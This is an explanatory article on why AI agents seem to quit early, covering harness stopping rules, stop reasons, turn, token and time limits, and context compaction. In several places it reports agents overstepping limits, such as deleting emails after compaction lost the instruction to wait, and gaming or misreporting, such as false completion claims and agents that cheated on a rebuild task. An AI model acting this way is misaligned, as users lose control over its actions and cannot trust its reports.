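# Why AI agents seem to give up: step limits, token budgets and reasoning-effort settings

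## How an agent's run comes to an end

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. At each step it might run a command, edit a file or search the web, and it reads the results before going on to the next step. A run can last hundreds of steps. It often ends with the job done, but sometimes the agent stops halfway and seems to have given up.

These early stops interest researchers because persistence is a mark of goal-directed behaviour. A system that tries another route when the first one fails seems to have the outcome as a goal, so stopping at the first obstacle can look like the lack of one. But when and how a run ended is an unreliable guide to an agent's goals, because the model shares control of the ending with an ordinary computer program. That program can close a run while the model is still working, or because the model left out a command it was about to give.

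### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test, so a program called the harness does these things for it. The harness gives the model its task, checks each response for a tool call (a request to do something), carries out the request, and adds the result to the text the model receives for its next response. One turn, or step, is one model response, usually with a tool call, plus the result that comes back.

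*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, gives the whole loop in about a dozen lines of pseudocode. The program keeps a list of messages that starts with the user's request. It sends the list to the model, appends the response, picks out the action, runs it as a terminal command, appends the output, and repeats. The loop ends if the action is the word "exit". The four authors also develop mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source coding agent with the same design.

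The list of messages grows with every turn, but a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the output of every command all count toward it. A single large file can use thousands of tokens.

Many current models write out their thinking before they respond. These reasoning tokens cost money and count against budgets like any others. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), can cap the tokens a model generates. The institute's *Setting Limits* specifies that reasoning tokens count toward that cap. An agent that thinks at length therefore has fewer tokens left for acting.

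### One small task, turn by turn

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* is a guide to a harness the company offers for its Claude models. A worked example in it starts with a request to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts.

1. The model calls the command line to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output: three failures.
2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests that goes with it. The harness returns the contents of both.
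3. The model edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three pass.

The model then reports in a short message that it has fixed the bug and the tests pass. Because the message contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop and gives the user the message, the cost and the token count.

Even in this short run, the number of turns depends on the counting method. Anthropic describes the run as four turns, but its turn cap counts only turns with tool calls, of which there were three. Inspect counts every model response and would record four. With Anthropic's cap set at two, the agent would have read the relevant files, but the run would have ended before the edit.

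The harness in this example does not check the closing message. The message happens to be true, since the tests passed in the third turn. If the model had skipped the second test run and written the same message, the run would have ended the same way.

### Stopping rules

A harness needs a test for whether the run is over. The simplest, already seen above, is to end the run at the first response without a tool call. Inspect also has a basic loop that works this way, as UK AISI explains in its guide to writing custom agents. OpenJarvis, a software project with its own version of mini-SWE-agent, replaced the original's submit command with this rule. When a response has no tool call, the OpenJarvis harness collects any changes the model has made to the code and treats them as the answer.

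Other harnesses wait for an explicit signal. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents Inspect's standard agent, which runs until the model calls a special submit tool. If a response contains no tool call, the harness sends the model a message telling it to proceed on its best judgement, or to submit if it believes it has finished. Gulati's (2025) *Notes on mini-swe-agent* lists two events that stop the original mini-SWE-agent: a command whose output begins with a fixed completion phrase, and a cost or step limit. If a response is badly formatted or a command takes too long, the harness adds an error message to the conversation and the loop continues. Gulati was writing about version 1, and the project's download page, PyPI's *Mini SWE Agent*, now offers version 2.

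The choice of rule can decide whether an agent appears to quit. Suppose that after the second turn of the auth.ts task the model writes, "The fault is in the expiry check. I will correct it and run the tests again," but attaches no tool call. Under Anthropic's rule the run is over, with the file unchanged and three tests still failing. OpenJarvis's harness would collect an empty set of changes. Inspect's standard agent would get the message to proceed, and its next response could well contain the edit, after which the run would continue as in the original example. mini-SWE-agent's harness would look for exactly one action, find none, and reply with a reminder of the correct format. The model's message is the same in every case, but someone reading the first transcript would report that the agent dropped its task after two turns.

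Models sometimes write that they are going to call a tool and then do not call it. UK AISI regards this as typically an oversight and gives it as one reason for having a submit tool. The institute gives no figure for how often this happens.

Requiring a submission makes quitting look rarer than it is. If a model concludes that it cannot do the task and says so, the harness sends it an instruction to continue or submit. The model may then find something new to try, submit an answer it expects to be wrong, or repeat itself until a limit ends the run. Plain quitting should therefore be rare in the logs, with some of it recorded as wrong answers and some as runs that hit a limit.

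The name of the harness also isn't enough to identify the stopping rule, because the rule depends on the settings. If a developer switches off Inspect's submit tool, the same agent stops at its first response without a tool call. Another setting allows several attempts, so that the harness scores each submission and lets the model continue after a wrong one. By default the model gets one attempt, so if it wrongly claims to have finished, the run ends.

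### Stop reasons

The harness usually reaches the model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. With each response comes a code for why the text stopped there. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven:

- `end_turn`: the model completed its response naturally.
- `tool_use`: the model is calling a tool and needs the result.
- `max_tokens`: the response reached the cap on the length of a single response.
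- `model_context_window_exceeded`: the response filled the context window.
- `stop_sequence`: the model produced a string that the developer had chosen as a stopping point.
- `pause_turn`: tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, reached their limit, by default ten rounds per request.
- `refusal`: the model declined to respond; safety classifiers return this code.

A stop reason describes one response, and a run may contain hundreds. Anthropic's harness issues a separate result code for the whole run, either `success` or one of several errors such as `error_max_turns`. When a limit ends the run, the result also includes the stop reason of the last response, which is ordinarily `tool_use`. In a log, this combination indicates truncation, meaning that the harness ended the run even though the model had issued another tool call.

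The codes help only if the harness acts on them. One short sample loop on Anthropic's page continues after `tool_use` and returns everything else as the final response. It also caps each response at 1,024 tokens, so a model that hit the cap halfway through writing a tool call would appear to have finished. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic tells developers to check for this case and retry with a higher cap. The harness also has to send a paused response back for the model to continue, or the run can end in the middle of a web search.

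The harness can also cause an agent to stop with `end_turn`, the code for a natural finish. Claude sometimes returns an empty response of two or three tokens just after a tool result, and to someone reading only the log, the agent seems to have stopped on its own for no reason. According to Anthropic, one common cause is a harness that adds text after each tool result. The user then appears to speak after every tool call, so the model ends its turn to let the user speak. Anthropic recommends removing the extra text first. If the empty responses persist, the developer can add a new message asking the model to continue, but sending the empty response back unchanged does not help.

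### The list of endings

The table lists the ways a run can end. Its codes come from Anthropic's documentation, and other harnesses use their own names.

| Ending | Who ends the run | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | Model | A submission, or a last response without a tool call; an outside check passes |
| False completion | Model | The same, with a claim of success; the outside check fails |
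| Declared impossibility | Model | The same code; the text gives a reason why the task cannot be done |
| Plain quitting | Model | The same code; the text claims neither success nor impossibility |
| Handing the task back to the user | Model | A closing question or request, or a call to a tool for asking the user |
| Turn, token, cost or time limit | Harness | A code or message for the limit, often with a tool call as the last response |
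| Full context window | Harness, or the API for a single response | `model_context_window_exceeded`, or a logged message with the reason |
| Refusal | Usually the provider's safety classifier | `refusal` |
| Crash | Neither | `error_during_execution`; the stop reason may be blank |

The first four rows can share a single code. In Anthropic's harness that code is `success`, which the company says means Claude "finished the task normally". The harness detects only a response without a tool call, so a message admitting defeat would also get this code. The code for a submission in mini-SWE-agent is similarly ambiguous. Gulati explains it as successful completion of the task, while Lieret and colleagues annotate it in their tutorial as "agent wants to stop". Their annotation is the safer guide, because the harness detects only the model's signal that it is stopping. Telling the four endings apart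 requires checking the work independently and reading the transcript. Even then, plain quitting is a looser category than abandonment, which depends on what the agent believed about its goal when it stopped.

Handing the task back to a person is harder to classify, because whether the run ends depends on how the agent asks. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes Inspect's `ask_user()` tool, which keeps the run open while a person answers. Under the simplest stopping rule, asking the same question in plain text ends the run. Anthropic's harness also has a question tool, but it denies every call to that tool in the mode that never prompts a person. When a tool call is denied, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An operator's permission setting can therefore make an agent that tried to ask for help appear to have given up.

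Crashes leave the least evidence. After a crash, Anthropic's harness may report a cost of zero, so anyone adding up costs could mistake a long run for one that barely started.

It is harder to tell from a score than from a log why a run ended. When a run hits a limit, Inspect scores whatever the agent had produced by then, and UK AISI notes that the result is nearly always "incorrect". An agent that quits or wrongly claims to be done gets the same mark. UK AISI adds to the confusion by describing a model that reaches the limit as "forced to give up". If the harness ended the run while a tool call was pending, the agent had not given up, and its score is not evidence of weak persistence.

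Some harnesses record enough detail to separate these cases. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate codes for its limits on turns, output tokens and total tokens, and distinguishes these from the cap on a single response and from a full context window. It also has codes for a run that someone cancelled and for one that paused for human input. Researchers can use these codes to exclude the runs that the harness ended, then judge persistence in the rest.

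## Limits on turns, tokens and time

Operators limit their agents because some runs would otherwise go on indefinitely. UK AISI says it included limits in Inspect because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, and because a command can hang. Guild's *Execution limits*, the documentation of a commercial agent platform, describes its caps as backstops that a healthy run stays well below. If a cap is that loose, a run that reaches it would almost always have failed anyway, so counting it as a failure does little harm. Many caps in research are tighter and can end a run while the agent is making progress. How soon they do so depends on what they count.

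### Turn caps

Besides its turn cap, Inspect offers a message limit, which counts every message in the conversation, including the instructions and tool results. If a run starts with two messages and each turn adds a response and one tool result, a limit of 30 messages stops the agent after 14 turns.

The amount of work in a turn can vary widely. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run several jobs at once, caps the main agent at 100 responses and counts each response as one step, regardless of how many tool calls it contains. A model that issues five commands per response can therefore run more commands before reaching the cap than a model that issues one at a time. Some harnesses also cap the work within a turn. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) allows 40 turns and compares caps of 25 and 80 tool calls within a single action. When an action reaches its cap,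 the harness interrupts it before the next tool call, but the run can continue.

The same model can have different limits in different agent programs. *PAST-Bench* (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7 in several programs and kept each program's own limits. The limit is 30 iterations in nanobot and 50 in Hermes, both with a 300-second timeout, while Agent-Zero has a 1,200-second timeout. The benchmark gives an episode that times out a score of zero and does not rerun it.

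When the harness checks the cap also matters. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, and its maintainers use mini-SWE-agent to compare models. The code and settings that SWE-bench (2025) published allow 250 steps and $3 per task, and the harness checks both limits just before each call to the model. If the 250th response contains the command that repairs the bug, the harness runs the command but then ends the run as `LimitsExceeded` instead of calling the model again. The model therefore can't confirm the fix or issue the submit command. That command also collects the changes, so the harness has nothing to hand over for grading, even though the repository contains the repaired code.

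A cap of 250 steps probably stopped few runs that would have succeeded with the models of the time. According to SWE-bench, most models that solved a task needed far fewer than 50 steps, and even Claude Sonnet 4, which took more steps than GPT-5, levelled off at around 100. Failing agents kept going for much longer. A generous turn cap on tasks of this size therefore mostly stops runs that were going badly.

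### What the harness does at the limit

mini-SWE-agent discards unfinished work. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) uses the same harness with an added limit of two hours per task, and counts any run that exceeds it as unresolved.

Other benchmarks grade whatever the agent has left behind. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, does this when time runs out. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, 11.8% of graded timeouts pass. In those runs the agent had already met the task's tests but had not yet declared itself finished, so discarding the work would have turned successes into failures. The same analysis found that timeouts, rather than wrong answers, dominated the results of the weakest agents. (It first removed roughly 27% of all trials because of infrastructure errors.)

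A benchmark can also give no score to a run that hits its limit. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs ran out of budget and so received no score. On every task, a substantial share of the configurations finished in some repeats and ran out of budget in others, although the repeats were identical, so whether a run hits its limit is partly luck.

A harness can also use the last turn to ask for a final answer. The log then contains an ordinary submission, so a reader may conclude that the agent settled for a guess, even though it would have kept working with more turns.

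| At the limit, the harness | What the results table shows | Does it look like giving up? |
|---|---|---|
| Discards the work | Zero, or "unresolved" | Yes, the same as an agent that quit without submitting |
| Grades the unfinished work | Usually a fail, sometimes a pass | Yes, if it fails |
| Gives no score | A missing run | No, but the run drops out of any average over scored runs |
| Asks for a final answer | An ordinary answer, right or wrong | Yes, like an agent that settled early |

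Labels can make the confusion worse. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, the agent has to file a report to end an episode. If it reaches the step budget first, the benchmark records `fail_no_report`. Readers may take this to mean that the agent neglected to report, when it may still have been working on the task. *RestoreBench* (2026), in which agents try to repair failed power-grid simulations, uses the clearer labels `BUDGET_EXHAUSTED` and `TIMEOUT`. Docker's *Budget* documents a harness that stops with a message naming the exact limit, and *Async-RBench* stores why a run ended separately from its score.

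An agent may also have made mistakes in a run that a limit ended. Under the labelling instructions in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a run that timed out and whose partial output contains a clear bug is labelled for both the timeout and the bug.

### Token budgets

Token budgets are harder to interpret than turn caps because two budgets of the same size can differ twentyfold in how long they last. The model receives the whole conversation again at every turn, and some budgets count all of these repeated tokens while others count few or none.

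Suppose, purely for illustration, that each turn adds 3,000 tokens to the conversation and that the harness never shortens it. The first turn processes 3,000 tokens, the second 6,000 and the *n*th 3,000 × *n*. The total after *n* turns is

3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,500 × *n*(*n* + 1).

After 40 turns the total is 2.46 million tokens, and turn 41 would bring it to about 2.58 million. A budget of 2.5 million tokens that counts re-reading therefore allows 40 full turns. The same budget allows about 833 turns if it counts each token only once and the context window is large enough for that many.

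Some budgets fall in between, counting re-read tokens at a discount. Model providers can store text they have already processed (called caching) and charge much less to read it again. If re-read tokens count at one tenth, the total after *n* turns is 150 × *n*² + 2,850 × *n*, and the same budget covers 119 turns.

| What the budget counts | Full turns on 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|
| All tokens, with re-reading in full | 40 |
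| New tokens in full, re-reading at one tenth | 119 |
| New tokens only | 833 |

When re-reading counts in full, doubling the budget to 5 million tokens extends the run only from 40 turns to 57. Long tool outputs also use up the budget quickly, because the agent re-reads them at every later turn. If each turn added 6,000 tokens instead of 3,000, the original budget would run out after 28 turns.

Real harnesses have versions of all these methods. Inspect counts all tokens by default, but a developer can write a formula that discounts input. It can also cap generated tokens alone, and the growth of the conversation doesn't affect that cap. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) counts cached input at one tenth weight and output at double weight. Because counting rules differ, readers can't tell how long a study's agents could work if it reports only "a budget of 2.5 million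 tokens".

When a limit is set in money, how much an agent can do before reaching it depends on the model's price. At the September 2026 prices that Sonthalia and colleagues list, mini-SWE-agent's $3 limit would buy 600,000 tokens of uncached input for Claude Opus 5 and 20 million for Qwen 3.8 Flash. An expensive model may therefore reach the cost limit long before the cap of 250 steps, at a point where a cheap model is still far from the cost limit.

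### Would more budget have helped?

The direct way to measure a limit's effect on an agent is to remove it. Sonthalia and colleagues did this with a benchmark in which an agent has to process millions of items, such as product listings, on a budget far too small to have a language model read each one. The agent has to build something that needs less compute, such as a short program or a small trained model, and write all its answers to one file. The researchers ran ten models twice on each of three tasks, for a total of 60 runs, each with a budget of ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens. The agents could check how much time and how many tokens remained at any point, and were warned in their instructions that the harness would stop them when either ran out.

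The token budget ended 21 of the 60 runs, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file. Four of the eight were GPT 5.6 Sol runs. In one run, the model reasoned that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of items by calling the model once per item. The budget ran out soon afterwards. The script's calls counted toward the same total as the agent's own responses, so a single command could use up tokens that would otherwise have lasted many turns.

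The researchers then repeated all 21 runs with a harness that still stated the budgets but no longer ended the run when the tokens ran out. On a task of telling AI-written text from human text, where chance scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. GPT 5.6 Sol's average rose from 0.500 to 0.800 on the same task and more than doubled on extracting product details. On judging whether products match a shopper's search, GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and remained at about half the score it achieves when it reads each item individually.

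Sonthalia and colleagues report averages for each model and task, but not how many of the 21 reruns improved. In the original experiment, 48 of 60 runs scored below the 95% confidence interval for the model's own item-by-item performance. With the reruns substituted, 47 of 60 still did.

The two findings are compatible. The item-by-item standard is hard to meet, so a run can improve a great deal and still miss it. The budget ended only 21 runs, so in at least 27 of the original 48 shortfalls the agent itself had declared the task complete. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of a file, treated them as the whole workload, and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

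Opus 5's score probably jumped more because the cutoff had caused work to be lost than because its answers slowly improved. One of its runs on the detection task scored 0.925. If that was one of the original two, their average of 0.713 means the other scored about 0.5, the benchmark's score for delivering nothing. In that case, removing the cutoff would have let a second run deliver an answer about as good as the first.

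These were fresh attempts, not continuations of the stopped runs, so the gains are harder to attribute to the extra tokens. A new attempt can do better by chance, especially when researchers repeat only the runs that ended badly. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used. Variation of that size could not easily explain the largest gains in *Agent in a Bottle*, but it could explain a shift from 48 shortfalls to 47.

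Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* comes closer to a continuation test, in which a stopped run resumes from where it was. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that agents need outside budget control. Ramp ran GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per task. At the limit, the run either ended incomplete or, with approval, continued to completion. At an illustrative 3,000 tokens per turn, 50,000 tokens last five turns if re-reading earlier turns counts toward the limit and 16 if it does not, so a limit of this size would stop many agents that were working normally.

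Ramp built a set of 100 tasks from runs that hit the limit. Half would succeed with more budget and half would fail. Ramp chose an even split so that approving every request for more budget would score no better than refusing every one. The set shows that a token limit can stop dozens of runs that would have succeeded, but it can't be used to estimate how common such runs are, because Ramp fixed their share at 50%.

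Ramp then asked six models to predict which runs deserved more tokens, based on a snapshot of the files changed, tests run and commands executed. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, so they could barely tell from the state of the work at the cutoff which runs would have succeeded. Ramp's description of the approvals needs caution, because it says four of the six models approved requests "in almost every case", while the accuracies in its table imply that all six approved between 53% and 59% of them.

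In another version, the coding agent had to decide at the limit whether to continue. It chose to continue 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the harness presented the two options neutrally. The agent had largely ignored the budget until the harness made it choose. A log would record its decisions to stop as the model's choice, but the limit and the wording of the question contributed to them.

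### Time limits

Many things outside the agent's control use up its time limit. The clock usually runs while the model's server generates a response, while a command executes, and while either waits for something else. If each turn takes 30 seconds for the response and 15 for a command, a 90-minute limit allows 120 turns. If a busy server stretches each response to 75 seconds, the same limit allows 60, and the agent may appear half as persistent.

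*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) traces lost time in Terminal-Bench 2 to two sources. Model servers responded slowly or failed, and the retries used up time meant for solving the task. Running several tasks on one machine also split its network connection, which slowed the software downloads that nearly every task requires. Relaxing the time and memory limits together raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, but this figure does not separate the two effects.

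Long thinking also takes time, so a higher reasoning-effort setting can make a run time out when it would otherwise have finished. *ARE* (2025) measured how much slow responses lower scores on tasks with deadlines, by comparing runs in real time with runs in which every action takes exactly one simulated second. Model speed made a significant difference, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost less in real time than slower models did. The researchers also saw lower scores when providers limited how often they could call a model, but left those results out because they could not reproduce them.

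Inspect can correct for some of this. It has an ordinary time limit and also a working limit, which excludes time spent waiting for a model connection, retrying failed requests or waiting for a person's approval. Time spent on slow but successful responses still counts toward the working limit. A limit on individual commands helps with slow tools. mini-SWE-agent's settings for SWE-bench stop any command after 60 seconds, so a command that hangs wastes a minute instead of the whole run.

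Memory limits can end runs too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processing power to no cap. Compared with strict enforcement, removing the cap raised the success rate by 6 percentage points and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%. Up to about three times the recommended resources, errors fell but the success rate did not clearly change, because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, agents began to succeed with methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers were busier at some hours, but it did not measure the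 effect.

Other evidence suggests that shorter time limits often reduce accuracy very little. *AlphaDiana* (2026) took recorded runs on problems with checkable answers and rescored them as if the time limit had been shorter. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, at least one shorter limit preserved 99% of the original accuracy. This is a weak test because that limit might be only slightly shorter, but the result is consistent with agents mostly succeeding early. It may not hold for longer tasks. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which allows 90 minutes, agents often completed many steps correctly but ran out of time before producing a finished product. The benchmark separates these timeouts from runs that the agent ended early, and attributes only 3% of unresolved runs to harness errors.

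### Terminal-Bench's timeout rules

Because more time can raise a score, Terminal-Bench requires everyone on its leaderboard to use the same limits. Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* specifies the default timeouts for the agent and the tests. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that a company called OpenBlock Labs set the limit for every task to 30 minutes. Most tasks had a limit of five minutes. The change lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. The organisers removed the agent's score, which had seemed to earn first place. OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits and came first again, so it had not needed the extra time to rank first. Terminal-Bench later included the episode in a list of cheating cases, but noted OpenBlock's claim that it had not known the rule.

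Equal limits make a comparison fair, but they can still be too tight for the task. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In some of them, an agent with the right approach could fail because the resource budget was too small for a valid solution to finish.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with ample resources, then choosing limits that do not affect the results. Agents now have eight hours for each task, and frontier models rarely or never time out. Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and also hit the cap on the length of a single response. The organisers think a setting that raises this cap to 128,000 tokens might have helped, but they had not switched it on.

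## What happens when the context window fills up

Even with no cap on turns, tokens or time, a long enough run fills the context window, and the harness then has to end the run or remove some of the context. If it removes something the agent still needs, the agent may break a rule it had been following, redo finished work or stop halfway. In a transcript, any of these can look as if the agent has dropped its goal.

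### How quickly the window fills

At 3,000 tokens per turn, a 200,000-token window fills up after about 66 turns, and a one-million-token window after about 333. According to the research institute Epoch AI, all models of the Claude 5 generation have a one-million-token window by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

How quickly the window fills depends on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded successful runs that averaged 8,800 tokens over 19 turns for bug fixes from SWE-bench, 35,300 tokens over 30 turns for web searches, and 122,800 tokens over 59 turns for workspace tasks with files and other tools. At those rates, a 200,000-token window would hold roughly 440 turns of bug fixing, 170 of searching or 95 of workspace tasks. Failed runs are often longer, so they are more likely to reach the limit.

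### Five ways to handle a full window

Suppose a user asks an agent to move twelve modules of a program to a new library without changing how other programs call them. The context window fills after the agent has finished seven of them.

One option is to end the run. This is truncation, and it leaves five modules untouched.

Another option is to drop the oldest messages and continue. Some harnesses protect the user's request from deletion. In others, the request is deleted first, and the agent can see its work on the seventh module but not the list of twelve. It may finish that module and stop, or rename functions that the user had asked it to leave alone. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by placing an instruction in the first message of conversations about 100,000 tokens long. When they kept only the last five turns, at most 0.4% of the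 instructions survived.

Clearing old tool results does less damage. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested a version in which the harness keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older output with a short placeholder. The request and a record of every tool call remain, so the agent still has the instruction to convert twelve modules. But it loses the contents of files it read earlier and may need to open them again, which a reader of the log might mistake for aimless repetition.

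Many harnesses use compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the harness replaces the history with the summary. Salle and colleagues say this usually happens when the window is 90–95% full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes harnesses that compact well before the window is full, because models tend to perform worse as the context gets longer. Others compact at fixed intervals, which often interrupts the agent in the middle of a sub-goal, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026).

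The damage from compaction depends on what the summary contains. If it records only that "the modules now use the new library", the agent may run the tests and submit with five modules unconverted, and the log will show a false completion. If it omits the finished modules, the agent may start on them again. The summary can also preserve a mistaken conclusion that the task is impossible. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent cannot detect such errors from the compacted context alone.

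Finally, the harness can clear the conversation and restart the agent with the original request and any notes it has written. The agent loses the rest of the conversation, and the notes help only if it reads them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had several models run a simulated business, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never retrieved one. Even without notes, the agent in the example could find the seven converted modules by looking at the files. An agent searching the web usually has no such record of its progress.

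### Search agents that overran the window

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested search agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. More than 20% of the test cases exceeded the model's 128,000-token context window. Without any way of managing the context, the model scored 51.4%.

DeepSeek then tried several strategies that took effect when the conversation filled 80% of the window. Replacing the history with a summary raised the score to as much as 60.2%, with an average of 364 steps per question. A simpler strategy called Discard-all, which deletes every earlier tool call and lets the model start again from the question, scored 67.6%, eliminating a third of the original failures. Many searches that had seemed too hard for the model had therefore failed because it ran out of room in the window.

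Surprisingly, deleting everything worked better than summarising it. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a search agent for medical information, suggests that conversations often overflow because the model adopted a poor search plan early and kept following it. Discard-all removes that plan along with the findings. It raised the agent's scores by 10.58 percentage points on the English version of BrowseComp and 9.58 on the Chinese one. Someone reading the log might think the agent had lost track of the task when it started its search from scratch, although restarting improved its chances.

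Discard-all also gives the agent more steps, which could account for much of the gain. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compared three strategies on 200 BrowseComp questions. Summaries scored 57.0% with 131 steps, Discard-all scored 66.0% with 302, and a team of agents working in parallel scored 68.5% with 721. Scores rose with the number of steps. But in DeepSeek's test, summaries took 364 steps and still scored well below Discard-all, so extra steps do not help equally under every strategy.

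*GLM-5* (2026) improved on Discard-all for BrowseComp by shortening older turns as the search went on and discarding the whole history if the context still exceeded 32,000 tokens. This combination reached 75.9% and beat Discard-all alone at every budget. Harder searches benefit less. On the benchmark in *LoHoSearch* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 6.8 points from Discard-all combined with a check before answering, reaching only 16.82%. The same strategies added 14.03 points on BrowseComp.

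Resetting earlier also has drawbacks. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that with a lower threshold, fewer searches failed inconclusively, but agents used more tool calls and left more runs unfinished. Early resets would therefore make agents look more persistent in a study that counted only inconclusive searches, and less persistent in one that counted only unfinished runs.

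These gains are best judged within each paper, because BrowseComp scores from different harnesses are not strictly comparable, as *Jais 3* (2026) states about its own results.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, its organisers published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness, which the organisers use to compare models from different companies, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

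The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. The 62.7% is from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
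| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness therefore made a difference of 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Both changes that ARC Prize describes affect what the model retains from earlier turns, so context management in this broad sense probably explains most of the gap. ARC Prize did not test the two changes separately, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from compaction.

An earlier experiment leaves the same question open. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI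 credits both changes but gives no separate score for either, and it has an interest in showing that its models do better with its own tools.

In the "none" row of the table, the Provider Adapter scored 61.5 points higher than the Standard harness. If that setting turns hidden reasoning off completely, the Provider Adapter had none to preserve, so the gap would have to come from compaction or some other difference in the record of earlier moves.

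The model also affects the score. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the newer model did far better even without OpenAI's features.

OpenAI's account also shows how such a harness can affect how persistent an agent seems. GPT-5.6 Sol thought for a long time before each move but made little progress. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. An observer who saw only the moves could easily conclude that the model couldn't follow a plan.

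### Losing the rules but keeping the goal

Summaries seem to lose some kinds of information more easily than others. Wang and colleagues asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. No agent deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

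When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number fell to 13. The missing instruction therefore explains much of the behaviour, but some agents deleted emails even with the instruction in their context. In all these cases, the agents appear to have kept the goal of clearing the inbox but not the limit the user had set.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted similar constraints into long conversations, and the summaries retained 17% of them on average. Retention was little better for users' own constraints, with no compaction method keeping more than 28.6% of the 126 taken from real bug reports. Length was part of the problem, since retention in one set of conversations reached about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. The researchers preserved more than 90% of constraints by having a small model pick them out of the user's messages and store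 them separately from the summary.

A run can lose more information as the harness compacts it repeatedly. Salle and colleagues examined runs in which agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no wrapping it and no internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the instructions for writing summaries were to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they started.

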